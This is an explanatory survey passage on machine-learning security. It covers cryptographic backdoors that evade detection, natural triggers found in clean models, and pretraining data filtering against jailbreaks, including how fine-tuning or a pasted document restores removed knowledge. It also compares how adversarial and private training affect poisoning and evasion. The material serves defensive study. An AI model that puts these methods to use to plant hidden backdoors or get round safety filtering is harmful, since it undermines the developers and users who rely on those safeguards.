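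One backdoor construction uses digital signatures and works for any model. The trainer adds a small component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, this component overrides the model's answer. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find an input that sets off the backdoor. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), as does most of cryptography. A client who can only query the model cannot efficiently detect the backdoor, but one who can read the model's code might notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't hide it.

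Another construction hides the backdoor even from a client who has all the weights and all the training data. It applies to a simple network that passes the input through a layer of cosine functions with random weights and trains only the final layer. The trainer uses the client's data and follows the prescribed algorithm, but draws the random weights from a specially constructed distribution. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips its sign and the model's decision. Telling these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers assume are infeasible in the worst case. A similar construction for networks with one layer of ReLU units relies on the assumed difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a faint pattern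 hidden in random data.

Suppose someone invented a training method that always produced models with no adversarial examples. A dishonest trainer could claim to have used it but deliver a backdoored model in which every input has an adversarial example close by, and no efficient test could tell the two models apart. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying that a given model is robust. When the client can see inside the model, their proof covers only the two simple kinds of network, and it is not known whether such a backdoor would survive further training of the hidden layer.

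Checking the data doesn't help against this attacker, because the hashes match, the labels are right, and no record contains a trigger. Kaneko's result explains why the attack has to avoid the data. If a trigger rule enters through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with enough examples can learn it, so the attacker can't keep it secret from the defender like a cryptographic key. The known cryptographic backdoors enter through the weights, the model's design or the randomness of training.

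A client can ask for proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Techniques for such proofs exist, but they add a great deal of computation. The proof is also insufficient if the trainer picks the random numbers used in training, so the client would have to supply them or generate them jointly with other parties, at least one of them honest. Briefly retraining the finished model may also fail to remove a planted weakness, because a trainer can build a network that further training steps leave unchanged.

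Smoothing still helps because it replaces the suspect model with a different one. The derivation of the certified radius holds for any *f*, including one that a dishonest trainer designed, so adding noise to the inputs stops any backdoor that needs a change smaller than the radius. But a trainer who knows how much noise the client will use can design the backdoor around a larger change, and adding more noise reduces accuracy on unmodified inputs.

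## Why models trained on clean data can still be evaded

Most evasion attacks target models that nobody has sabotaged. Spammers who used the "good word" attack, for example, did not need to alter the training mail. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that cleaning up training data won't make evasion fade, because much of the weakness comes from patterns that occur in clean data.

### Useful patterns that an attacker can fake

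Suppose the word "minutes", as in the minutes of a meeting, occurs in 60% of legitimate emails and 10% of spam, and half of all mail is spam. Let *y* be 1 for legitimate mail and −1 for spam, and let the feature *f*(*x*) be 1 if email *x* contains the word and −1 if it doesn't. The average of *y* times *f*(*x*) measures how well the word predicts the label. It is 0.2 for legitimate mail and 0.8 for spam, or 0.5 overall, so an accurate filter should use the word. Once spammers add "minutes" to everything they send, the average for spam falls to −1 and the overall average to −0.4, which means the word now predicts the opposite label.

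Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this idea a general form. In their terms, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] > 0$$

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

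The word "minutes" is a useful but non-robust feature. Ordinary training selects features for usefulness, regardless of robustness, so a model will rely on any such feature it finds. An auditor can't fix this by cleaning the archive, because the emails containing "minutes" are authentic and correctly labelled, and deleting them would remove real information about legitimate mail.

### Training on labels that look wrong

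In a photograph, a non-robust feature might be a faint texture that people can't see. To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. They trained an ordinary classifier, then chose a new class for every training image and changed the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class. They labelled the changed image with the new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new model on these images and tested it on normal images with normal labels. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

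| Training data | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new model classified normal CIFAR-10 photographs with 63.3% accuracy, whereas guessing would give 10%. When the new class was random, the visible content of an image was unrelated to its label, so the model must have learned from the tiny changes. Its accuracy implies that the same faint patterns also occur in unaltered pictures of each class, because changes that only exploited quirks of the first classifier would not have helped the new model classify normal photographs.

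The fixed rule is a harder test. If every dog is relabelled "cat", visible dog features predict "cat" in training, and a model that relies on them will get normal dogs wrong. The model still reached 43.7% accuracy, so it had given considerable weight to the invisible patterns even though visible ones were available.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They used an adversarially trained model to rebuild each training image, starting from an unrelated picture and adjusting it until the model's internal representation of it matched that of the original. A new classifier trained in the ordinary way on these images had good accuracy and some resistance to attack. When they rebuilt the images with an ordinary model instead, the new classifier had almost no resistance.

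Changing the data can therefore make evasion harder, but this kind of change has little to do with data integrity. The method needs a model that is already robust, replaces genuine images with synthetic ones that would all fail a hash check, and removes patterns that were accurate.

### Adversarial examples that really are bugs

The 2019 result prompted several objections. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. A standard attack changes an image *x* to reduce the target model's loss for the wrong class *t*. Nakkiran's attack also requires ten other models, trained on the same task, to keep giving the right answer *y*:

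$$\min_{x'}\ \ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\ell\big(f_i(x'),\,y\big)$$

This steers the search towards flaws specific to the target and away from patterns that all the models have learned. The results below compare the two attacks in one set of tests on CIFAR-10.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target model | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained model in the same way | 82.5% | 1.7% |
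| Accuracy on normal images after training on the relabelled examples | 33.2% | 2.8% |

The new examples fooled the target just as reliably but rarely fooled another model, and a classifier trained on them learned nothing useful about normal images.

In another experiment, Nakkiran linked evasion to wrong labels. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule could have withstood a change of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when a large network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of only 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to bend its decision boundary close to ordinary images. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier.

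This is the best support in these experiments for the claim that cleaner data hinder evasion, but it comes from a toy problem, and stopping training early worked without correcting any labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that bugs can cause adversarial examples but replied that fixing bugs won't be enough as long as useful non-robust features also exist. They also pointed out that examples that exploit a shared feature transfer between models, while Nakkiran's examples do not. Transfer matters a great deal to an attacker who can prepare examples only on a surrogate model.

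Gabriel Goh raised a different problem. The small changes in the relabelled dataset might also have slightly strengthened robust features, which the new model could then learn from. This could happen when the new classes are random, but under the fixed rule the robust features still point to the wrong class, so they can't explain the 43.7%.

Later work has questioned how useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs* used only models trained to predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found these features much less useful in models trained without labels. It also found that models trained on the "robustified" images were largely non-robust under a stronger attack, which weakens the evidence that editing a dataset can stop evasion. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggested that many non-robust features are small parts of things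 people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, a filter could hardly remove them without damaging the image. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights.

The dispute is therefore about how much of the weakness each cause explains. It makes little difference to someone deciding whether to clean the data, because the features are genuine information and most of the bugs come from how a model fits its data. Cleaning can address only the mislabelled records.

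### Triggers that nobody planted

An attacker can often find something that works like a planted trigger in a model with no poison in its training set, even though backdoors seemed to be the one weakness that clean data would rule out. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call these natural backdoors. They searched 56 models downloaded from public sources, which they assumed were clean. Of these, 40 classified images, 14 classified text and two analysed software.

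For the simplest kind of trigger, a patch, the search looks for a pattern δ and a mask *m* that sets which pixels the pattern replaces:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The search adjusts *m* and δ until the model gives a chosen answer for as many images as possible, while a penalty keeps the patch small. The search usually needed only 100 to 300 sample images.

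Every model had at least one natural backdoor, and the search found 315 in total. One patch made a standard ImageNet classifier give the same wrong answer for 94% of 50,000 images. The patch covered 0.9% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for a planted trigger from earlier work. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed a text classifier's verdict about 90% of the time.

The total of 315 includes some easy cases. One type of trigger covers half the picture with an image from another class, so its success rate of nearly 100% is unsurprising. Small patches are stronger evidence, with an average success rate of 88% across 20 CIFAR-10 models.

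The researchers traced the problem mainly to the datasets. They built triggers on three models and tried them on others with different designs but the same training data. Most triggers worked more than 70% of the time. When they retrained one model from scratch with different settings, such as the batch size or the optimiser, triggers from the original still worked at least about half the time. The models had probably all learned the same low-level patterns. This also explains why defences against planted backdoors did badly. Pruning, for example, deletes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, but a natural trigger uses neurons that the model needs for normal images.

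Adversarial training helped to some extent but substantially reduced accuracy. Tao, Wang and colleagues examined five ImageNet models that others had trained against attacks of different strengths. At the weaker settings, they could still find patches that worked more than 70% of the time. At the strongest setting, a working patch had to be larger than their size limit, but accuracy on normal images had fallen from 75.8% to 56.1%. Results were uneven for triggers that change an image's overall style, such as its colouring. Their success rate fell to 20% at one moderate setting, which lowered accuracy by five points, but was back at 60% at a stronger one. This kind of adversarial training guards against small changes spread over the whole image, whereas a patch makes large changes to a few pixels.

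Retraining a model on the triggers took fewer resources. The table shows how often natural triggers succeeded against a CIFAR-10 model before and after this retraining.

| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Patch | Colour filter | Learned style | Half of another image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 95.0% | 47.6% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Hardened against patches | 91.0% | 26.9% | 35.9% | 73.3% | 100% |
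| Hardened against style changes | 92.0% | 82.1% | 0% | 35.8% | 100% |

Hardening lowered accuracy by no more than about two points, though CIFAR-10 is an easier task than ImageNet, so the two drops aren't directly comparable. Each version mainly protected against the kind of trigger it was trained on, so a defender has to guess what form the attack will take and can't find out by inspecting the training records.

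### More data instead of cleaner data

If the records are already correct, having more of them can still help. Suppose each example has 10,000 features, and every feature averages 1 for class +1 and −1 for class −1, with random noise of standard deviation 5. A simple classifier averages its training examples, after reversing the signs of those in class −1, to get a weight $w_j$ for each feature. It then predicts the sign of

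$$s=\sum_{j=1}^{10{,}000} w_j\,x_j$$

One training example is enough for accuracy above 99.9%, because thousands of weak hints add up. For an example of class +1, *s* averages about 10,000. Now let an attacker move every feature by up to 0.5. The best attack pushes each feature against its weight, which lowers *s* by

$$0.5\sum_{j=1}^{10{,}000} |w_j|$$

After one training example, the weights are mostly noise and their average size is about 4.1. The attack lowers *s* by about 20,000, so the classifier gets nearly every attacked example wrong. After 25 training examples, much of the noise has cancelled out and the average size is about 1.2. The attack now lowers *s* by only about 5,800, and the classifier gets nearly every attacked example right. All the training records were authentic in both cases. The single-example classifier failed because it had learned thousands of accidental weights.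 These weights barely affect normal accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them all at once.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that the gap between the two data requirements can grow with the number of features in a setting like this one. They also trained networks on subsets of standard image datasets and found that the networks needed significantly more examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on normal images.

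The extra examples don't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits a model's error under attack into ordinary mistakes and predictions that change when the input changes slightly. A trainer can measure the second part without knowing the right answer, so unlabelled images can reduce it. The paper's method improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

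However, more data does not always help. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for some simple models that extra data can widen the gap in accuracy on unaltered inputs between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that extra data could even make an adversarially trained model less accurate on such inputs when the attacker used in training was strong. Neither result covers accuracy under attack, so they don't contradict the finding that more data helps there.

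A company that gathers more web data to help its model resist evasion may make the model easier to poison. The open web is the cheapest source of unlabelled examples, but Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can easily alter what a dataset builder downloads from it. Souly and colleagues also found that adding clean text does little to reduce the effect of a fixed number of poisoned documents.

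### Why jailbreaks need no tampering

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text and picks up knowledge from it. Developers then train the model to refuse certain requests, which changes how it responds but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it. A jailbreak exploits the remaining knowledge by putting a forbidden request in a form that the refusal training didn't prepare the model for.

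A language model can recognise forbidden requests by signs, such as their wording or language, that are useful in the training examples but easy for an attacker to change. Such an attack can work even if nobody has tampered with the pretraining text or the refusal examples, and cleaning either of them would not remove the knowledge that the attacker wants.

A developer can, however, leave dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining text. This is content selection, which differs from protecting integrity. A published paper on how viruses spread may be unaltered, correct and from a known source, so it would pass every integrity check, but a content filter would remove it because of the information it contains.

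### What Deep Ignorance removed

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested content selection on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but used a harmless stand-in for it, the kind of specialised biology covered by the public test WMDP-Bio.

The filter started with a list of technical terms, about 6,000 of them according to EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*. It flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. The strong version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of the higher-quality text used at the end of training. A weaker version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a small language model trained to recognise the unwanted biology, and discarded only 5% of that stage's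 text. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

Many WMDP-Bio questions give away their answers. Choosing the longest option gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each option separately, so it couldn't compare them. The models trained on filtered data scored around chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no clear loss.

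The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout the 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

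The resistance is modest in absolute terms. The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. Suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 US dollars to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

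Filtering the training data failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading a particular abstract, and gave the models that abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied text.

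### Later results on filtering

Anthropic reported a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's lead over guessing shrank by 2.9 points from 8.7. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss. This is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance* because the unfiltered model had little harmful knowledge to begin with, and they did not test whether fine-tuning or information supplied in the prompt could restore what filtering removed.

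Choosing what to remove is also hard. In one case, the classifier that did best on artificial examples of harmful text was no help as a second check on real pretraining documents. Filtering with both classifiers slightly increased the model's harmful knowledge.

Rathi and Radford tried filtering out individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The effect of both methods grew with model size.

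Token filtering also withstood fine-tuning better than unlearning did. To restore normal performance on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a leading method for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject. This advantage grew with model size. However, larger models recovered with less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, whichever method the developer had used, and fine-tuning can still restore what filtering removed from a large model.

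*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) went beyond filtering the training data by adding training steps that deliberately made the model worse at the unwanted subject. To bring a one-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered model, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone.

These later results support *Deep Ignorance*, but they come from small models and mostly concern harmless medical knowledge. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data for Evo 2 leave out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, and that the open version of ESM3 leaves out many viral proteins.

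Harmful documents that filters miss remain a problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that confines unwanted knowledge to a designated set of weights, which the developer can then delete. It cites a test in which this approach still worked when the developer had identified only half of the harmful samples. Filtering fails under that condition. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about filtering. They found that even a poor classifier can be effective if the developer sets it to remove more text and trains for longer.

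### How refusals and missing knowledge fail

A refusal depends on the model classifying a request correctly. If one prompt gets past this check, the attacker has access to everything the model has learned about the subject, and the same technique may work for other subjects. If the model never learned the subject, a successful jailbreak stops it from refusing but doesn't supply the missing knowledge. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* gives the example of a model that never refuses questions about bombs but can't explain how to make one.

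To get a useful answer from a filtered model, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, and the model improves only as it receives more. Rathi and Radford found that during fine-tuning, the "unlearned" model recovered its grasp of medical text almost immediately, while the filtered models recovered gradually.

Filtering therefore works best against jailbreaks that seek specialised facts found in a small share of the training text, and much less well against requests that need only ordinary skills, such as writing insults. O'Brien and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes left safety-trained models easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model must be trained on some toxic language to recognise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

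A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. They think it only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

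An attacker who has a document containing the dangerous knowledge can paste it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then adds little, since anyone able to find the document could read it directly. This argument is weaker when an AI agent can find scattered sources and work out how to combine them. They also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could put the model's ability to use supplied documents to good use. The company could offer the public a model without the dangerous knowledge and give trusted users access to a database that supplies it.

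## Training methods that affect both poisoning and evasion

Clean training data does not prevent most evasion attacks, but a single training method might protect against both poisoning and evasion. A model whose answers stayed the same however an attacker changed the input would be immune to both backdoor triggers and adversarial perturbations. Theory supports this idea under strict assumptions. In experiments, adversarial training has defeated some poisons and strengthened others. Differentially private training can weaken a backdoor but may make evasion easier.

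### Backdoors and spare capacity

Suppose a spam filter gives a weight to each word in a 10,000-word vocabulary and classifies an email by the sign of the total weight of its words. Real mail uses only 6,000 of these words. The other 4,000 weights have no effect on real mail, so training can set them to any value without causing errors. A poisoner can therefore turn any unused word into a trigger, like the odd phrase in the earlier spam-filter example.

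Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, generalise this example. Each input *x* is a list of *d* numbers, but real inputs all lie in a smaller space of *s* dimensions. A linear classifier with weights *w*\* gets every real input right. The attacker's trigger adds a fixed change η at right angles to the space of real inputs, and poisoned training adds a multiple *c* of η to the weights. The classifier's totals for a normal and a triggered input are then

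$$\langle w^*+c\,\eta,\;x\rangle=\langle w^*,x\rangle \qquad\text{and}\qquad \langle w^*+c\,\eta,\;x+\eta\rangle=\langle w^*,x\rangle+c\,\|\eta\|^2$$

The total for a normal input doesn't change, because *x* and η are at right angles. The total for a triggered input has an extra term, and a large enough *c* (positive or negative) lets the attacker get any answer. The attacker doesn't need to know which directions real data leave unused, because a random direction will almost always work if *d* is large enough compared with *s*.

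Manoj and Blum call the room for such extra rules "memorization capacity". They define it as the largest number of separate regions of the input space that a type of model can label in any combination while still agreeing with the correct rule on real data with probability 1. The linear classifier has a memorization capacity of at least *d* − *s*, so the spam filter can hold at least 4,000 backdoors at once.

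They prove that a backdoor attack exists whenever the triggers available to the attacker leave a capacity of at least one. The number of poisoned examples the attack needs does not depend on the number of clean ones, consistent with what Souly and colleagues later found in language models. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor attack can succeed by their definition. The capacity is zero, for example, for a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, when real data can occur anywhere in a solid region around the origin. Every weight then affects some real input, so the attacker has none free to use.

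More varied data can therefore remove spare capacity even when more data of the same kind would not. This works only if the model is no more flexible than its task requires. Suppose inputs are points on a line and the correct answer changes twice along it. A model that can change its answer ten times has room for at least four exceptions, even if real data cover the whole line. Manoj and Blum calculate this capacity only for simple models like these, but large neural networks are far more flexible than most tasks require.

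### When filtering and robust training are the same problem

Adversarial training conflicts with a backdoor. It requires genuine spam to remain "spam" after a simulated attacker has added any permitted trigger. The poisoned emails are also spam with a trigger, but their labels say "legitimate". A classifier can't satisfy both demands, so its adversarial loss stays high:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\text{trigger}}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(\text{trigger}(x_i))\neq y_i\big]$$

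Suppose a defender trains a model to minimise the share of training examples that it gets wrong under the worst permitted trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, if this loss is low, the model resists every permitted trigger, including the attacker's. If it is high, the defender knows that something is wrong with the data and can reject them.

Manoj and Blum then prove that backdoor filtering and robust learning are nearly equivalent tasks. In backdoor filtering, the defender looks for a subset of the training data on which adversarial training produces a robust model. In robust learning, the defender may use any method to get a robust model from the full, poisoned dataset. If at most a third of the data are poisoned, a filter is enough for robust learning as long as it keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a dataset that some model can fit robustly. Conversely, a learning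 method that tolerates a certain share of bad examples can serve as a filter when the poisoned share is half that size and no more than a sixth. Intuitively, a robust model classifies triggered spam as spam, so its predictions differ from the labels of the poisoned emails, which exposes them.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- A trigger never changes the true class of an input.
- The defender knows the full set of permitted triggers.
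- There are enough clean examples, and the type of model is restricted enough that good results in training carry over to new data.
- The defender can find the model with the lowest adversarial loss.

Finding that model may take too much computation when the model is a neural network. The equivalence therefore concerns how much information the data contain. It extends to computing time only where this minimisation is efficient, as it is for some linear classifiers.

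This is the closest theoretical link between data integrity and resistance to evasion, but a filter isn't sufficient on its own, because the defender still has to run adversarial training on the filtered data. Manoj and Blum's small experiment on MNIST handwritten digits shows why. Their trigger was a faint "X" in the top left corner, which changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They added it to images of digits other than 0, labelled these images "0", and trained a small network with and without adversarial training against changes of up to 0.3.

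| Share of training data poisoned | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Error under evasion, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Error under evasion, adversarial training | Adversarial loss on the training data, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 27% |
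| 30% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 19% | 41% |

The training method affected resistance to evasion far more than the cleanliness of the data did. With clean data, the ordinary network had no backdoor but got every image wrong under an evasion attack. The adversarially trained network got only 10% wrong even when a fifth of its training data was poisoned, and the backdoor trigger no longer worked. Its accuracy on normal images remained between 94% and 98%.

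The last column rises by roughly the share of poisoned data, as the theory implies. A defender could treat such a rise as a warning sign, but only of heavy poisoning. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise the figure by about 0.1 points, but Manoj and Blum's estimates are accurate only to about two points. The defender would also need to know what figure to expect from a clean dataset.

This test favoured the defence because the trigger was one of the changes the network had trained against. A real attacker can choose a trigger outside that set.

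### Why adversarial training stops some poisons and strengthens others

Some poison contains no trigger and is meant only to ruin a model's accuracy. In a "delusive" attack, the poisoner slightly alters training images and leaves their labels correct. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, show why adversarial training is a natural defence. Let *x* be an original image with label *y*, and let *x*′ be its poisoned version, which differs from it by at most ε. The original lies within the range that adversarial training searches around the poisoned image, so

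$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x'+\delta),y\big)$$

The right-hand side is the loss that adversarial training reduces. Averaged over all images, it is an upper limit on the model's error on the clean originals, which the defender never sees. Tao and colleagues found that adversarial training largely restored the accuracy lost to delusive attacks. They attribute this partly to the way it discourages the model from relying on non-robust features, the faint patterns that evasion attacks also exploit.

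The limit is useful only if training makes the right-hand side small, which a poisoner can try to prevent. Duddu and colleagues cite later work by Wen and colleagues, who lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models by tampering with robust features instead. The inequality also covers only unaltered inputs, so it doesn't conflict with the "hypocritical" poison of 2022, which reduced accuracy under attack but left accuracy on normal images intact. It doesn't cover inputs that contain a backdoor trigger either.

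Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) reported the opposite effect for backdoors in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, finding that making a network more robust to adversarial examples made it more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, wrote that its experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet partly supported this finding and that its analysis of the causes was preliminary. The meta-review gave a narrower interpretation, that robust models rely on different features from ordinary ones and so are more likely to learn triggers that agree with the image's true class.

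Suppose a poisoner puts a small checkerboard on some photographs of birds and leaves the label "bird" unchanged. An ordinary network can recognise those birds by their shape and faint textures, so it relies less on the checkerboard. Adversarial training makes the textures unreliable because the simulated attacker can reverse them. But if that attacker can change each pixel only slightly, it can't erase a pattern of black and white squares. The checkerboard therefore remains a reliable sign of a bird, and the network may give it more weight.

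Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard trigger to 0.5% of the training images, all from the target class. When the simulated attacker could change every pixel value slightly, the backdoor worked better as the permitted change increased, up to 12 brightness levels out of 255. At 12 levels, the trigger worked every time and accuracy on normal images was about 80%. At 16 levels, the trigger almost never worked, but accuracy had fallen to about 70%. Weng and colleagues' finding therefore holds for smaller permitted changes but reverses for larger ones.

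The kind of change simulated in training mattered more than its size. Gao and colleagues also tried spatial adversarial training, in which the simulated attacker moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. With this training, the checkerboard patch almost never worked, and accuracy was about 85%. They suggest that moving pixels distorts a small patch enough to make it useless as a sign of the class.

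The results were different for a trigger that covers the whole image, such as a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into each poisoned photograph. Adversarial training against changes of only four brightness levels cut this attack's success rate from 98% to 5%, whereas spatial training left it at about 80%. Random changes of either kind were much less effective than adversarial ones. Among models with similar accuracy on normal images, the Hello Kitty trigger still worked 57% of the time on those trained with random noise, and the checkerboard trigger worked 45% of the time on those trained with random movements.

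These findings are compatible because adversarial training makes a model's answers stable only under the changes included in training. Delusive poison and Manoj and Blum's faint "X" both fall within the range of changes that the defenders trained against, so they lose their effect. A bold checkerboard falls outside the range of small changes in pixel value, and training within that range can make the network depend more on the checkerboard. The same mismatch explains why, in the previous section's experiments, natural patch triggers still worked in unpoisoned models after moderate adversarial training. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises the literature as finding that robustness to some adversarial attacks may increase vulnerability to backdoors, which is accurate as long as the claim is limited to some attacks.

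A defender who doesn't know the trigger can train against several kinds of change. Gao and colleagues trained against both small changes in pixel value and small movements, and tested seven different kinds of trigger. On CIFAR-10, average backdoor success fell from 97% to 2%, and no trigger worked more than 6% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the average fell from 98% to 5%, though one trigger still worked 23% of the time. But the training also reduced accuracy on normal images, from 94% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 56% on CIFAR-100.

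They also designed an attack specifically against adversarial training, but it succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is weak evidence that no attack can defeat adversarial training, because the same attack succeeded at most 49% of the time even against ordinary training. They used a defence invented for evasion but measured only backdoor success and accuracy on normal images. The combined method trained against changes of just two brightness levels, so it may offer little resistance to stronger adversarial examples.

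### Using adversarial examples to remove a backdoor

Adversarial examples can also help a defender after a model has been backdoored. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) made adversarial examples from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images without aiming for any particular wrong answer. A clean model's wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the classes, while most of a backdoored model's wrong answers were the backdoor's target class, whichever class the poisoner had chosen. The backdoored model's internal representations of the adversarial examples also resembled those of images containing the trigger.

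An attacker who doesn't know about the trigger may therefore unknowingly exploit the backdoor with an ordinary evasion attack. Securing the training data thus gives some protection against evasion, as well as against the poisoner who planted the trigger. Removing the backdoor wouldn't remove all adversarial examples, however, since the clean model had them too.

Niu and colleagues repair a suspect model by fine-tuning it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Because these examples resemble triggered images, the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class. As the backdoor fades, the same procedure becomes ordinary adversarial training and makes the model more resistant to evasion. The defender needs a small additional dataset, which may contain some poisoned images. The method alternates between repairing the model and using the repaired model to find those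 images, which it then uses to weaken the backdoor further. Niu and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier backdoor defences and was competitive with leading defences against evasion.

The repair method differs from adversarial training on the original poisoned data, which its developers say can't be relied on to stop backdoors. It uses adversarial examples from a model that has already learned the backdoor, so they point towards the trigger. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess what kind of change the poisoner used.

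### How private training limits poisoned records

Differential privacy protects the people whose records are in a dataset, but it also limits what a poisoner can achieve with a few records. Training is differentially private if adding or removing any one record hardly changes the probability of any result. For two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *O* of possible trained models,

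$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\ \le\ e^{\epsilon_{dp}}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta_{dp}$$

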